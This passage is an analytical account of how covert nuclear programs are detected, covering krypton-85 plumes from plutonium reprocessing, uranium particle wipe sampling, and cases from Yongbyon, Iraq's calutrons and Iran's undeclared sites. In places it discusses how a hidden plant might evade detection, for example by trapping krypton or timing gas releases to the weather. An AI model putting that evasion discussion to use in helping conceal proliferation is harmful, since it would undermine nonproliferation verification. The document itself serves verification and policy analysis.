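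The laboratory also looked hot in October and November 2023 and in March 2024, when the IAEA saw no sign that the steam plant was operating. Beyond Parallel itself warns that the laboratory's dark roofs and valley location can trap heat, and considers the laboratory the hardest part of Yongbyon to judge.

The IAEA identified Yongbyon's newest enrichment plant without needing heat evidence. According to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026), the agency compared satellite images of a new two-storey building with state-media photographs of Kim Jong Un's June 2026 visit, which showed centrifuges on both floors. It estimates that the building can hold up to 28 cascades.

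### Heat as a first lead

Published accounts of the discovery of Natanz, al-Kibar, Fordow and Kangson do not mention heat. *Uranium Signatures* calls it a "nonspecific signature", most useful for following the start-up and shutdown of known plants. A search of a whole country for warm roofs would also pick up its foundries, bakeries and power stations. Even at Yongbyon, the hottest building in the July 2023 image was a foundry next to the reactor.

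Warm water would be a better lead. If a remote stretch of river stayed ice-free all winter below a building with no known industrial purpose, an analyst would have good reason to look more closely. But someone would have to be checking that river, and the reactor would have to be running. The reactor at al-Kibar never ran. If Israel had waited for a warm plume in the Euphrates, the reactor would already have been making plutonium, and bombing it could have scattered radioactive material along the river.

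## Krypton-85 and the detection of plutonium separation

Thermal images of Yongbyon were a poor guide to whether workers there were separating plutonium. Separation also releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is a far more specific sign than warmth. Nuclear fission is the only significant source of the gas, and most of it reaches the air when plants reprocess used fuel. A fresh plume is therefore good evidence of a reprocessing plant upwind. Analysts looking for a hidden plant must distinguish its plume from gas released by other plants. Making that distinction has become much harder since intelligence services first tried this method.

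### How the gas escapes

When a uranium atom splits in a reactor, it leaves smaller atoms behind, and a small share of these are krypton-85, a gas that stays in the fuel, inside sealed metal tubes. To reach the plutonium, workers at a reprocessing plant cut the tubes into short pieces and dissolve the contents in nitric acid. Cutting releases the gas that has collected in gaps inside the tubes, and the acid releases the rest. The ventilation system then carries the krypton up the stack.

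Fuel that contains 8 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium also contains only about 7.5 grams of krypton-85, according to *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018). That krypton has a radioactivity of about 110 terabecquerels (TBq), or 110 trillion decays a second, and an ordinary reprocessing plant releases all of it. The plant also releases some tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, but with only about one eighty-fifth of the krypton's radioactivity. Filters stop all but a few billionths of the caesium-137.

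Krypton is a noble gas and hardly reacts with anything, so filters that catch iodine do not catch it and rain does not wash it out of the air. Much of the krypton-85 remains after the fuel has spent several years in storage, because its half-life is 10.8 years. Radioactive xenon is also a noble gas, but its half-lives are a few days or less, so it decays before anyone cuts the fuel. Centrifuge halls and computing centres release nothing comparable.

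Krypton-85 matters because a reprocessing plant can be hard to recognise from above. A purpose-built plant has a long, narrow building with thick walls, which satellites may photograph during construction. But in 1977 engineers at Oak Ridge, an American nuclear laboratory, outlined a "quick and simple" plant that would fit inside an existing factory. A winery, a dairy or an oil-processing works could supply the stainless-steel tanks. Schoeppner writes that a state could in theory build such a plant in four to six months and separate 8 kilograms of plutonium in about a week. The workers might receive high doses of radiation, but the factory would look the same from outside.

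An operator could try to trap the krypton. The best-developed method cools the waste gas until the krypton separates as a liquid, and it can capture 99 per cent or more. Engineers have tried it at reprocessing plants in the United States and Japan, though not in routine operation, and ozone can build up in the equipment and explode. Activated charcoal also absorbs krypton, but it can catch fire when operators heat it to recover the gas. A state would have to build a prototype, and a leak could release weeks of stored krypton at once. Because of these problems, a hidden plant might not be able to suppress the gas completely, but a state could still try. Trapping 99 per cent would reduce the krypton emissions of a plant that separated 8 kilograms of plutonium a week to the level of an untrapped plant that took nearly two years to separate the same amount.

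### A background from declared plants

Krypton-85 leaves the atmosphere only by decaying. Military and civil reprocessing plants have released it since the 1940s, and winds have spread it around the world. *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85* (Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker, 2015) puts the average for 2006 at 1.5 Bq per cubic metre in the northern hemisphere and about 1.3 in the southern. The southern figure is lower because that hemisphere has had almost no reprocessing plants and exchanges air with the north only slowly. The total amount in the atmosphere stopped growing around 2005, when France cut back its reprocessing.

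Analysts could subtract a steady background, so variation in the background causes more trouble. Most of this variation comes from two civil sites, La Hague in France and Sellafield in Britain, which together produced over 90 per cent of the world's emissions when Schoeppner made his estimates. By his figures for 2010, La Hague released nearly five times as much krypton on an average day as a hidden plant would release in separating 8 kilograms of plutonium. A plume from La Hague may therefore raise the krypton in a sample taken in Germany far above its usual level, even when no hidden plant exists.

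Schoeppner and two colleagues simulated a year of emissions from the ten plants active in 2010. On about 40 per cent of the world's land, known plants regularly raised the concentration more than 10 per cent above the background. The team then added hypothetical secret plants. One in central France made no visible difference to the map. One on the Great Plains of North America also stayed mostly hidden, although no active plant was nearby, because strong, steady winds diluted its gas. One in South America stood out much better.

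Sellafield was due to stop reprocessing in the early 2020s, which should have slightly lowered krypton-85 levels over Europe. But La Hague released about five times as much as Sellafield, and the new plant in China's Gansu province will add to the background if it is operating.

### Eight kilograms in a week

Suppose that a hidden plant separates 8 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in a week. Schoeppner assumes a release of at least 16 TBq per kilogram of plutonium, so the total is 128 TBq. Spread evenly over the 604,800 seconds in a week, this gives:

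128,000,000,000,000 Bq ÷ 604,800 s ≈ 210 million Bq a second

The next step is to estimate how much air the gas mixes with. Assume a wind of 5 metres a second and a plume that, after 100 kilometres, is 20 kilometres wide and fills the lowest 1,000 metres of the atmosphere. Each second, the wind carries 5 × 20,000 × 1,000 cubic metres, or 100 million cubic metres, through that cross-section. The dilution factor, which is the concentration for each becquerel released per second, is therefore one hundred-millionth (10⁻⁸ seconds per cubic metre):

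210,000,000 Bq/s × 10⁻⁸ s/m³ ≈ 2.1 Bq per cubic metre

The plume would raise the concentration by about 2.1 Bq per cubic metre, from 1.5 to about 3.6. Schoeppner counts a sample as suspicious if it exceeds the background by two standard deviations, a measure of spread that here combines measurement error with fluctuations from known plants. The measurement error is about 3 per cent, or 0.045 Bq per cubic metre. In regions he classes as medium, these fluctuations have a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.5. The threshold is therefore a rise of about 0.13 in the least variable of these regions and about 1.0 in the most variable, so the plume would exceed it in all of them.

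A slower plant releases the same total over a longer time, so its plume is weaker:

| Time to separate 8 kg | Rise inside the plume at 100 km (Bq/m³) | Above the threshold? | Average area in which the plume is detectable (Schoeppner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 2.1 | Yes | 120,000 km² |
| One month | 0.5 | Only where the air is calm | 23,000 km² |
| One year | 0.04 | No | 850 km² |

The first plume covers an area as large as North Korea, while the last would fit inside a circle with a radius of about 16 kilometres. A state that is willing to wait therefore has a large advantage, although waiting also gives inspectors a year to find the plant.

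These figures apply to air inside the plume. If a station collects air for a whole week and the plume passes over it for a tenth of that time, the average rise from the fastest plant is 0.2, which would be too small to detect in much of Europe.

### Measurements around Karlsruhe

West Germany had a small reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe, and researchers collected weekly air samples at five distances from it between 1985 and 1988. They worked out how often a sample would have revealed the separation of 4 kilograms of plutonium in a week:

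| Distance from the plant | Share of weekly samples that would show it |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 km | 80–90% |
| 5 km | 70% |
| 39 km | 40% |
| 130 km | 15% |

False alarms made up less than 3.5 per cent of samples at distances up to 40 kilometres.

The results need an adjustment because the plutonium at Karlsruhe was not weapons-grade. Krypton-85 is a fission product, so its amount depends on how many atoms have split. Fuel for a power station stays in the reactor for a long time. Many atoms split and some of the new plutonium is used up, so there is a lot of krypton for each kilogram of plutonium that remains. An operator who wants weapons-grade plutonium removes the fuel early, before too much of the plutonium-239 has turned into heavier isotopes, so there is less krypton per kilogram. The Karlsruhe fuel released an average of 28 TBq per kilogram of plutonium, and the researchers expected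 about half as much from weapons-grade material. The percentages for 4 kilograms at Karlsruhe therefore apply to 8 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, which is one significant quantity. Either amount corresponds to a release of about 112 TBq, close to the 128 TBq in the worked example.

A 15 per cent chance of detection at 130 kilometres is of little use against a fast plant. If a state separated 8 kilograms of plutonium in one week and stopped, the station would have only one opportunity to detect it. If the plant continued at the same rate for ten weeks, and detection in each week was independent of the others, the chance of at least one detection would rise to 80 per cent, but the state would by then have 80 kilograms.

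The researchers also calculated the smallest detectable rates of separation, which were 2 grams of weapons-grade plutonium a week within a kilometre of the plant and 1,000 grams a week at 130 kilometres. Schoeppner describes such rates as "reliably detectable", which is too strong at the longer distance, where even a plant separating plutonium at eight times that rate would be detected in only 15 per cent of samples. They are better described as the rates a station can detect when the wind is right. The smallest detectable rate also depends on local conditions. At Tokai in Japan, it was 6,300 grams a week at 60 kilometres, six times the Karlsruhe figure for 130 kilometres.

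A station with a false-alarm rate of 3.5 per cent could produce nearly two false alarms a year, and a hundred such stations could produce three or four a week. Analysts can tolerate this rate around a single known plant. Schoeppner calculates that two or three stations in the most common wind directions would be enough to check that Israel's plant at Dimona, or North Korea's at Yongbyon, had stopped reprocessing. Even a station in south-western Jordan would detect krypton-85 from Dimona on about 10 per cent of days if the plant separated 18 kilograms of plutonium a year. Several months without a detection would be fairly good evidence of a shutdown.

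### Searching a region with random samples

Searching for a plant whose location is unknown takes many more stations. Forty are enough to check the whole world for radioactive xenon from a nuclear test, because the air normally contains little of it. But krypton-85 from a small plant cannot be distinguished from the background beyond a few hundred kilometres. Placing stations 300 kilometres apart would require more than a hundred for Europe alone, and a test-ban station costs one to two million dollars to set up. An operator could also use weather forecasts to release gas when the wind would carry it between stations.

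In *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing* (2016), Schoeppner and Glaser concluded that a fixed network seemed too expensive. They proposed collecting air at random places around the world and analysing it in regional laboratories. Even with this method, they thought only plants separating at least 8 kilograms of plutonium a week had a chance of being found at a feasible cost.

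Two years later Schoeppner was more hopeful. He estimated that about 50 random samples a day over 10 million square kilometres, roughly the area of China or the United States, would give a 90 per cent chance of finding a plant before it had separated its first 8 kilograms of plutonium, if that took the plant a month. If it took a year, he estimated that about 150 samples a day would be needed.

The calculation is simple. Let *a* be the area in which the plume is detectable and *A* the whole search area. A random sample misses the plume with probability 1 − *a*/*A*. If aircraft take *n* samples a day for *d* days, the probability that all of them miss is:

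(1 − *a*/*A*)^(*n* × *d*)

For a 90 per cent chance of success, this must equal 0.1. With *a* at 23,000 square kilometres, *A* at 10 million and *d* at 30 days, *n* is about 33. Schoeppner's figure of 50 implies a smaller plume, of about 15,000 square kilometres. This difference matters little compared with the effect of the weather. In his study of the Middle East, he found that the detectable area varied by a factor of about two in either direction from one plant site to another.

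In *Detecting Clandestine Reprocessing Activities in the Middle East*, Schoeppner simulated plumes from 16 imaginary sites on every day of 2010. Detecting medium and large plants across all 24 countries of a proposed nuclear-weapon-free zone, an area of 15.1 million square kilometres, would take just under 100 samples a day. For a plant that separated 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, the number ranged from 85 to 310. The lower end applies if the operator releases all the gas on one day a week, since a short, dense puff stays detectable over a wider area than a continuous trickle. If aircraft covered only the ten countries that had nuclear programs or plans for them, about 50 samples a day would be enough for the medium and large plants.

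The 2016 and 2018 conclusions differ mainly in how large an area the method is expected to cover. Schoeppner and Glaser wanted to cover the world. The number of samples grows in proportion to the area, so at 50 a day for every 10 million square kilometres, the world's 149 million square kilometres of land would need about 750 a day. The same technique looks manageable for a single region. Feasibility also depends on money, and a government worried about one neighbour may pay for more sampling than an international agency can.

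Repeated sampling makes detection much more likely. In their 2015 simulation, Schoeppner and colleagues calculated that a single round of 100 random samples across the world's land would have an 11 per cent chance of hitting the plume from a simulated plant in South America. If aircraft repeated the sampling daily for a month and the plume stayed about the same size, the chance would rise to roughly 97 per cent.

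A more serious objection to the hopeful estimate is that it counts successful detections but not false alarms. If background concentrations followed a normal distribution, about 2.3 per cent of samples from clean air would exceed the threshold of two standard deviations. At 50 samples a day, this would produce about one false alarm a day, or 34 in a month. A search with a 90 per cent chance of success produces on average two or three genuine detections in that month. The real ratio of false alarms to genuine detections may be worse, because concentrations downwind of a plant have more extreme high values than a normal distribution would produce.

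Analysts could reduce false alarms by sampling again at the same place the next day, as Schoeppner suggests, or by using weather records to trace the air back to its source. They could also raise the threshold, but then they would need more samples. Publishing La Hague's daily emissions would let them predict many of the false alarms, although Schoeppner estimates that this would cut the number of samples needed by only about 10 per cent. Ending civil reprocessing would help far more in the long run. Without new emissions, about 85 per cent of the krypton-85 would decay within 30 years, and a search of the whole Middle East would then need about 10 samples a day.

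Getting permission to fly is a further difficulty, because a recent plume stays in the lowest one or two kilometres of the atmosphere and an aircraft has to fly low over the country to sample it. Schoeppner calculates that two or three samples a day would cover all of North Korea, and that one aircraft based in a neighbouring country could collect them. But North Korea would have to let the aircraft in, and in other countries the IAEA would first need its board's approval.

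### Estimating Soviet plutonium

Late in the Second World War, the United States sent aircraft over Germany to collect air and test it for radioactive xenon, which would have suggested a working reactor. Germany never got one running. After the war, American and British intelligence turned their attention to the Soviet Union. To learn what a plutonium plant emits, the Americans deliberately released large quantities of radioactive material from their own plant at Hanford, Washington, in 1949. One trial focused on iodine and another on krypton-85.

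The British then fitted Canberra bombers with a compressor that filled bottles in the bomb bay with outside air. The aircraft flew secretly over the Soviet Union, usually above 6 kilometres, and laboratories in Britain measured the krypton. At that height gas from recent releases has mixed with older gas, which helped in estimating total Soviet plutonium production. In 1958 the two governments concluded that the Soviet Union had enough weapons for almost any war plan, and the original program ended, but similar flights continued well into the 1960s. The United States also placed sampling equipment in its consulates and other buildings abroad.

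In the 1980s, independent American scientists made their own estimate of the Soviet plutonium stock from published measurements of krypton-85. They calculated the total amount of the gas from its average concentration in the northern hemisphere, corrected for decay, and subtracted the known amount released by American plutonium production. Most of the remainder was Soviet, so they could estimate the stock from the amount of krypton released per kilogram of plutonium. The method worked because two countries had produced nearly all the krypton. It would be much less accurate today, when most of the gas comes from civil plants.

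These measurements did not require knowing where the plants were. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, writes that by 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet centre that produced plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and he gives most of the credit to overhead imagery. German scientists who had returned home after working in the Soviet program had supplied much of the early information on its sites. Bukharin also credits the American network for sampling radioactive releases with important data, though on the development of Soviet nuclear technology rather than the location of sites. Enrichment releases no similar gas, which made it harder for American analysts to detect. In 1964 they thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union was enriching much uranium with centrifuges, but it completed a full industrial centrifuge plant that year.

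### North Korea and the suspected second plant

The reprocessing laboratory at Yongbyon was well known by the 1990s, and the question was when it was operating. According to American press reports repeated by Schoeppner, Russian intelligence officers installed CIA detection equipment in Russia's embassy in Pyongyang during that decade. Most writers on the subject assume that the equipment measured krypton-85. Russia's foreign intelligence service denied the story (Interfax, *Russian Foreign Intelligence Service denies secret deal with CIA against North Korea*), but it would probably have done so whether or not the story was true.

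Pyongyang was at least a sensible location for a detector. It is about 100 kilometres from Yongbyon, and Schoeppner's simulations suggest that if North Korea was separating 8 kilograms of plutonium every two months, a detector there would pick up krypton-85 on about 15 per cent of the days when the plant released it. That would be about 18 days in a four-month campaign with daily releases. At the same separation rate, a detector outside the country would probably miss the gas, because hills and local winds keep the plume near the plant.

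At the end of 2002, North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors. Its roughly 8,000 used fuel rods contained an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, and by July 2003 it had told the United States that it had reprocessed them all. American satellites had seen movement between the building where the rods were stored and the reprocessing plant, but this did not establish that North Korea had dissolved them. Then Japanese media, citing American sources, reported that krypton had been detected near Yongbyon, according to The Washington Times (2003).

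A week later, the New York Times article *North Korea Hides New Nuclear Site, Evidence Suggests* (Sanger and Shanker, 2003) reported that sensors on North Korea's borders had recorded raised levels of krypton-85. Computer analyses of the winds appeared to rule out Yongbyon as the source and pointed to a second, secret plant, perhaps inside a mountain. One senior American official called the evidence "very worrisome, but still not conclusive". PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Reportedly Operating Secret Nuclear Facility* (2003) notes that South Korean officials played down the evidence.

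This is the only published case in which krypton seemed to point to an unknown plant. If North Korea had reprocessed all the rods in about six months, it had separated roughly 8 kilograms every two months. Schoeppner thinks that at this rate, gas from Yongbyon would rarely be detectable abroad. The detection may therefore mean that the gas came from a plant nearer the border, as the American analysts suspected, or that the sensors recorded something close to the limit of detection. In the second case, the analysts had little data with which to trace the air back through mountainous country. The measurements and wind calculations remain secret, so outsiders cannot choose between these explanations on the technical evidence.

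BBC's *North Korea's Intelligence* (2003), a commentary published two days after the newspaper report, noted that no government had publicly confirmed a detection. It also warned that krypton would not show how many rods North Korea had processed, and that the release might be a deliberate bluff. A bluff would still require cutting open some used fuel, but a small part of North Korea's stock might have been enough.

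Nobody has publicly confirmed a second plant since. Schoeppner's list of the world's reprocessing plants, published 15 years later, includes only Yongbyon for North Korea. A small plant could have closed or escaped notice for that long, but a misreading of the winds is the more likely explanation.

Even if the plant did exist, krypton was probably not the first clue to it. Sanger and Shanker write that senior American officials had long worried about a second plant, and that the known one had run too irregularly to account for all the rods. A South Korean agent of unknown reliability had also reported a plant north-east of Yongbyon. The krypton readings strengthened this suspicion and roughly indicated where to look. No published account credits krypton with the first clue to a hidden plant that proved to be real. There may be an exception, because governments keep most of their air-sampling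 results secret, but a confirmed discovery of this kind would have been hard to keep secret for so long.

Few secret programs have reached the stage at which krypton-85 could reveal them. Syria's reactor at al-Kibar never ran, so it produced none. If Syria had run the reactor and reprocessed its fuel, the first krypton plume would have appeared only when workers began to separate the plutonium, shortly before it could be used in a bomb.

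## Uranium traces and environmental sampling

Enrichment plants leak a little uranium, although they release no krypton-85. When uranium hexafluoride gas escapes, it turns into particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. These stick to walls, pipes and shoes, and inspectors can collect them with a cloth. Wipe samples have provided some of the best evidence of secret enrichment, in Iraq in 1991 and in Iran since 2003, but inspectors have to know which building to sample.

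### From a leak to an isotope ratio

Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air to form uranyl fluoride, a solid. *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (Kemp 2008) collects measurements of the particles' size. Small puffs of gas produced particles of 0.05 to 0.08 micrometres, while most of those caught on air filters after a large accident at an American plant measured 1.3 to 1.6 micrometres. Even these larger particles fall less than half a millimetre a second, so one takes more than an hour and a half to sink from a three-metre ceiling to the floor, and a draught can carry it into the next room in that time.

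The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), written for the US Congress, describes how inspectors collect the particles. They wipe a surface with a very clean piece of cloth or paper and seal it in two plastic bags, one inside the other. They can take the wipe in a room adjoining the one with the machines, because people, equipment and air currents carry particles there. Thorough washing is unlikely to remove them all. Outdoors, inspectors can wipe window ledges or pick pine needles, which have a sticky residue.

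Inspectors can easily contaminate their own samples. In Iraq, a scientist from an American national laboratory apparently left particles from the laboratory at several sites, where inspectors unknowingly collected them.

Suppose a wipe picks up 100,000 equal particles of natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and one particle of 90-per-cent uranium. A bulk analysis, which measures everything on the cloth together, gives an average of 0.712 per cent, a relative difference of about an eighth of a per cent from natural uranium. The most accurate instrument in common use in 1995 measured the ratio of the isotopes to within about half a per cent, so a bulk analysis would have missed the enriched particle, although measuring that particle alone would clearly show that it was enriched.

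The difficulty is finding it among the others. The US Air Force's laboratories fixed the particles to clear plastic and put them in a nuclear reactor, where some of the uranium and plutonium atoms split and left tracks in the plastic. Technicians followed the tracks under a microscope and picked out the particles that had made them. They then heated each one on a filament until it vaporised, gave the atoms an electric charge and sent them through a magnetic field. Lighter atoms curve more sharply, so the instrument, a mass spectrometer, could count each isotope separately. (Laboratories can now also find and measure particles with a beam of ions, without using a reactor.)

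A particle of uranyl fluoride one micrometre across contains about 6.5 billion uranium atoms. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, laboratories in the mid-1990s needed 5 million atoms to detect uranium and 5 billion to measure its isotopes fully, so a single particle of this size was just enough for a full measurement. A particle half as wide has an eighth as many atoms, so laboratories could detect its uranium but not fully measure the isotopes.

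Natural uranium has almost the same share of uranium-235 everywhere, so a different share means that somebody has altered it. An enrichment plant can leak particles at any stage of the process, and these may range from depleted uranium to the highest enrichment the plant has reached. Highly enriched particles at a plant that supposedly makes only reactor fuel are strong evidence that it once made something else. Uranium-236 forms in reactors, so its presence shows that the plant has handled uranium from used fuel. The ratio of uranium-234 to uranium-235 can help identify the enrichment method, because lasers and magnets separate these two isotopes from each other and other methods largely do not.

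### Why the method fails at a distance

Most pipes in a centrifuge plant operate below atmospheric pressure, so if one cracks, air leaks in and very little gas escapes. Kemp wrote in 2008 that there was no publicly known way to detect or identify a centrifuge plant from more than a few kilometres away. In trials at declared nuclear sites in the 1990s, the IAEA sometimes found traces several kilometres from the plant, but the owners were not trying to hide those plants. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a small, well-built plant with good filters, making enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, could be quite difficult to detect.

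Kemp therefore proposed looking for the conversion plant that makes the uranium hexafluoride, where the pipes carry the gas above atmospheric pressure. He considered a conversion plant supplying a centrifuge plant that makes one bomb's worth of uranium a year. Using the leakage from an American plant of the 1960s, he estimated that the conversion plant would lose about 10 grams of uranium hexafluoride a day. In his simulation, the concentration of uranyl fluoride 200 to 300 kilometres away was about 10⁻⁷ micrograms per cubic metre of air.

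City air typically contains about 100 micrograms of solid particles per cubic metre, so the plant would contribute one part in a billion of the solids caught on a filter. Ordinary rock contains about 1.7 parts per million of uranium. If all the solids were rock dust, the filter would collect well over a thousand times as much natural uranium as uranium from the plant. A laboratory could not distinguish the two by their isotopes, because a conversion plant does not enrich uranium. It would have to detect the uranyl fluoride itself, which does not come from rocks.

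Kemp knew of methods that could detect one part in a billion, but none that was certain to work on this compound in such a mixed sample. The estimate also depends on the leakage from a single old plant and assumes that no declared conversion plant is nearby. An accident would be much easier to detect, but a covert plant this small would fill only about one large cylinder a year. At the American plant where the large accident happened, about one cylinder in 11,600 had lost all its contents. Inexperienced operators would probably have accidents more often, but hardly often enough for inspectors to rely on detecting one.

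Eight years later, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (Kemp, 2016) found that nobody had deployed a robust detection system. Kemp attributed this to high costs, the limits of detectors, uncertainty about how much nuclear facilities release, and the ease of countermeasures. He thought more research could improve the prospects for detection, but he expected long-term verification to depend on other methods because of the countermeasures.

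Rivers are easier to monitor than air because a trace found in water must have come from upstream, whereas changing winds make the source of an airborne trace harder to locate. In the mid-1990s the IAEA sampled water, sediment, plants and animals at 50 river stations in Iraq every two years. This gave it a high probability of detecting significant plutonium production, but a small plant might escape detection because it can keep most of its liquid waste indoors.

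### Iraq's calutrons

Iraq's calutrons (electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium) worked on the same principle as the mass spectrometers that later helped expose them. A calutron fires a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter isotope more sharply, and collects the two isotopes in separate places. The United States used calutrons to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb but soon replaced them with gaseous diffusion because they were expensive and inefficient.

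Iraq began exploring the method in 1982, the year after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the entire weapons program cost perhaps $5–10 billion and had a staff of about 27,000. Iraq developed the machines at Tuwaitha, its declared research centre, where the IAEA regularly inspected two reactors but not the undeclared buildings nearby.

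Iraq built the full-scale plant at Tarmiya, 45 kilometres north of Baghdad. The main building measured about 80 metres by 120, and two smaller ones beside it contained 132 transformers of one megawatt each. Inspectors estimated that the plant would have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year if it had worked as designed. Its power supply was more than a thousand times what modern centrifuges would need for that output. Such a large supply should have been an excellent clue, but the main cable to the site ran underground. The site also had no air defences or multiple fences, because the military had closed off the surrounding area.

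During the Gulf War, intelligence analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or missile factory. An American pilot who had been diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment. This convinced the Americans that the building was important. They destroyed the site and its twin at Ash Sharqat, in northern Iraq, in large air raids without knowing what either was for. Health.mil's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination* says that Ash Sharqat was still under construction. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reports that the Americans did not attack a site at Furat because they thought it was a general industrial facility. Iraq had intended to produce centrifuges there.

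According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, most experts had concluded that Iraq was using centrifuges. Davis and Kay call it a major error that intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts all failed to consider electromagnetic separation. Only 8 of the 70 electromagnetic separators, or calutrons, planned for the main hall were operating when the war began, so an infrared satellite would have had far less heat to detect than at full production. But an analyst who had considered this method would have looked for a large power supply, and the layout of the transformer buildings beside a process hall later helped inspectors recognize that Iraq had used calutrons.

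### Hostages, a defector and a convoy

The Americans may have got their first hint of the calutrons from particles found on hostages. According to the CIA, Saddam Hussein held more than 800 foreigners as human shields at strategic sites in Iraq and Kuwait in late 1990, and released them at the end of the year. In the summer of 1991 an unnamed American official said that specialists had removed particles from hostages held near nuclear sites, and that the particles were evidence of calutrons. Most later accounts say the particles were on the hostages' clothing.

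If this is true, Iraq unintentionally helped its enemies collect samples by taking the hostages to the right places. It would be a rare case of particles showing analysts where to look. But the evidence is thin. The same official said the agencies did not consider the particles conclusive until they had more direct information. Davis and Kay do not mention the hostages, and the Office of Technology Assessment begins its account of sampling in Iraq with the inspectors. The finding also had little apparent effect, since analysts were still misreading Tarmiya during the war, after the hostages had gone home.

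The defector is better documented. An Iraqi fled the country in May 1991, while the first inspection team was there, and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. The team had already ruled out centrifuges and missiles at Tarmiya. The engineer's testimony made the purpose of the power supply and the chemical buildings much clearer.

Iraq had removed most of the equipment before the inspectors came. Surveillance in May and early June showed Iraqis repeatedly burying, uncovering and moving large round objects, possibly the poles of magnets. On 28 June inspectors arrived without notice at a military compound at Fallujah. The guards kept them out but let some climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed it. Iraqis shot at the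 photographers, who kept their film. Under pressure from the United Nations, Iraq declared its enrichment programs in July.

The first eight inspections produced 464 samples of dust, soil, plants, water and other non-nuclear materials. Laboratories found that some contained enriched or depleted uranium that matched nothing Iraq had declared. The most surprising finding was extremely depleted uranium. One sample, scraped from the collector of a calutron, contained only 0.06 per cent uranium-235, whereas commercial enrichment plants usually leave about 0.3 per cent in their waste. Calutrons, which separate isotopes electromagnetically, can leave much less than commercial plants. Only lasers could also have done this, and nobody believed that Iraq was ahead of the West in laser enrichment.

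The Office of Technology Assessment attributes Iraq's admission to the samples together with other evidence, while Davis and Kay attribute it to the confrontation at Fallujah and the pressure that followed. The confrontation is the more likely immediate cause, because Iraq declared the programs within days of it. But the uranium showed that Iraq had operated the machines, when the photographs could show only that it had them.

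Sampling also missed an important part of the program. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its reactor fuel. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* says that this effort came to light only after General Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, defected in 1995. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, the Iraqis meant to divert the fuel just after a routine IAEA inspection in November 1990. Traces of this uranium on a wipe would not have looked suspicious, because Iraq had declared the fuel to the IAEA.

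IAEA staff later believed that routine sampling in the 1980s would easily have exposed the work at Tuwaitha. That is probably true of the buildings Iraq used. But the Office of Technology Assessment argued that Iraq might have moved the work elsewhere if it had known that inspectors would take wipe samples. A separate site would have cost more and might have been easier to spot by other means.

The IAEA made sampling a central part of the reforms it began in 1993. Cooperating states let it test the method at enrichment plants, reactors, reprocessing plants and research centres, and in most cases the samples confirmed what the owners had declared. The agency depended heavily on American laboratories, particularly to analyse single particles, because few other countries had laboratories that could match their precision. The United States also helped the agency build its own clean laboratory.

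### Kalaye Electric

In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that Kalaye Electric, the Tehran front company that the NCRI had named, had made centrifuge parts in its workshop, but said nobody had tested centrifuges with uranium there or anywhere else. This was hard to believe, because engineers normally test centrifuges with uranium hexafluoride before installing them in large numbers, and Iran was about to start a pilot plant.

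Iran let inspectors look at parts of the workshop in March but refused to let them take samples. When they took samples in August, they noticed that Iran had altered the building considerably since March. The samples still contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium hexafluoride between 1998 and 2002. Because the workshop had contained nuclear material, Iran should have declared it even under the older reporting rule, so it was a covert facility in the strict sense.

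The highly enriched particles suggested that Iran had secretly made material close to what a bomb needs. Iran said they had come into the country on second-hand centrifuge parts. In 2005 Pakistan, the original source of the centrifuge design, gave the IAEA some of its own old parts for comparison. The agency concluded that the results, on balance, supported Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched particles. An isotope ratio can show how highly enriched the uranium is, but a particle carried on a machine part may turn up thousands of kilometres from where the uranium was enriched.

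The wipes disproved Iran's claim that it had never used uranium in its tests, but they did not prove that it had made highly enriched uranium. Clean wipes would have been weaker evidence for Iran's claim than the traces were against it. A new plant that has never handled uranium may have no traces to find, so sampling in 2009 could not have settled what Fordow was for.

### Turquzabad and the undeclared sites

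In September 2018, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the United Nations General Assembly that Iran was keeping nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district on the edge of Tehran. He showed a photograph of the gate and urged the IAEA to go there at once. Iranian media described the place as a carpet-cleaning works. Commercial satellite images showed that shipping containers had stood in the yard and that Iran had removed them that year.

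Inspectors took samples at the site early in 2019, and laboratories found particles of processed natural uranium. Later analysis also found particles with altered isotope ratios. Iran suggested that saboteurs might have contaminated the site, but the IAEA did not find this explanation credible. Syria had similarly blamed Israeli missiles for the uranium at al-Kibar. Because Israel had an interest in the accusation, an independent laboratory result was much more persuasive than Netanyahu's photograph. But the IAEA would have had no reason to sample this warehouse, among the thousands around Tehran, if Israel had not given it the address.

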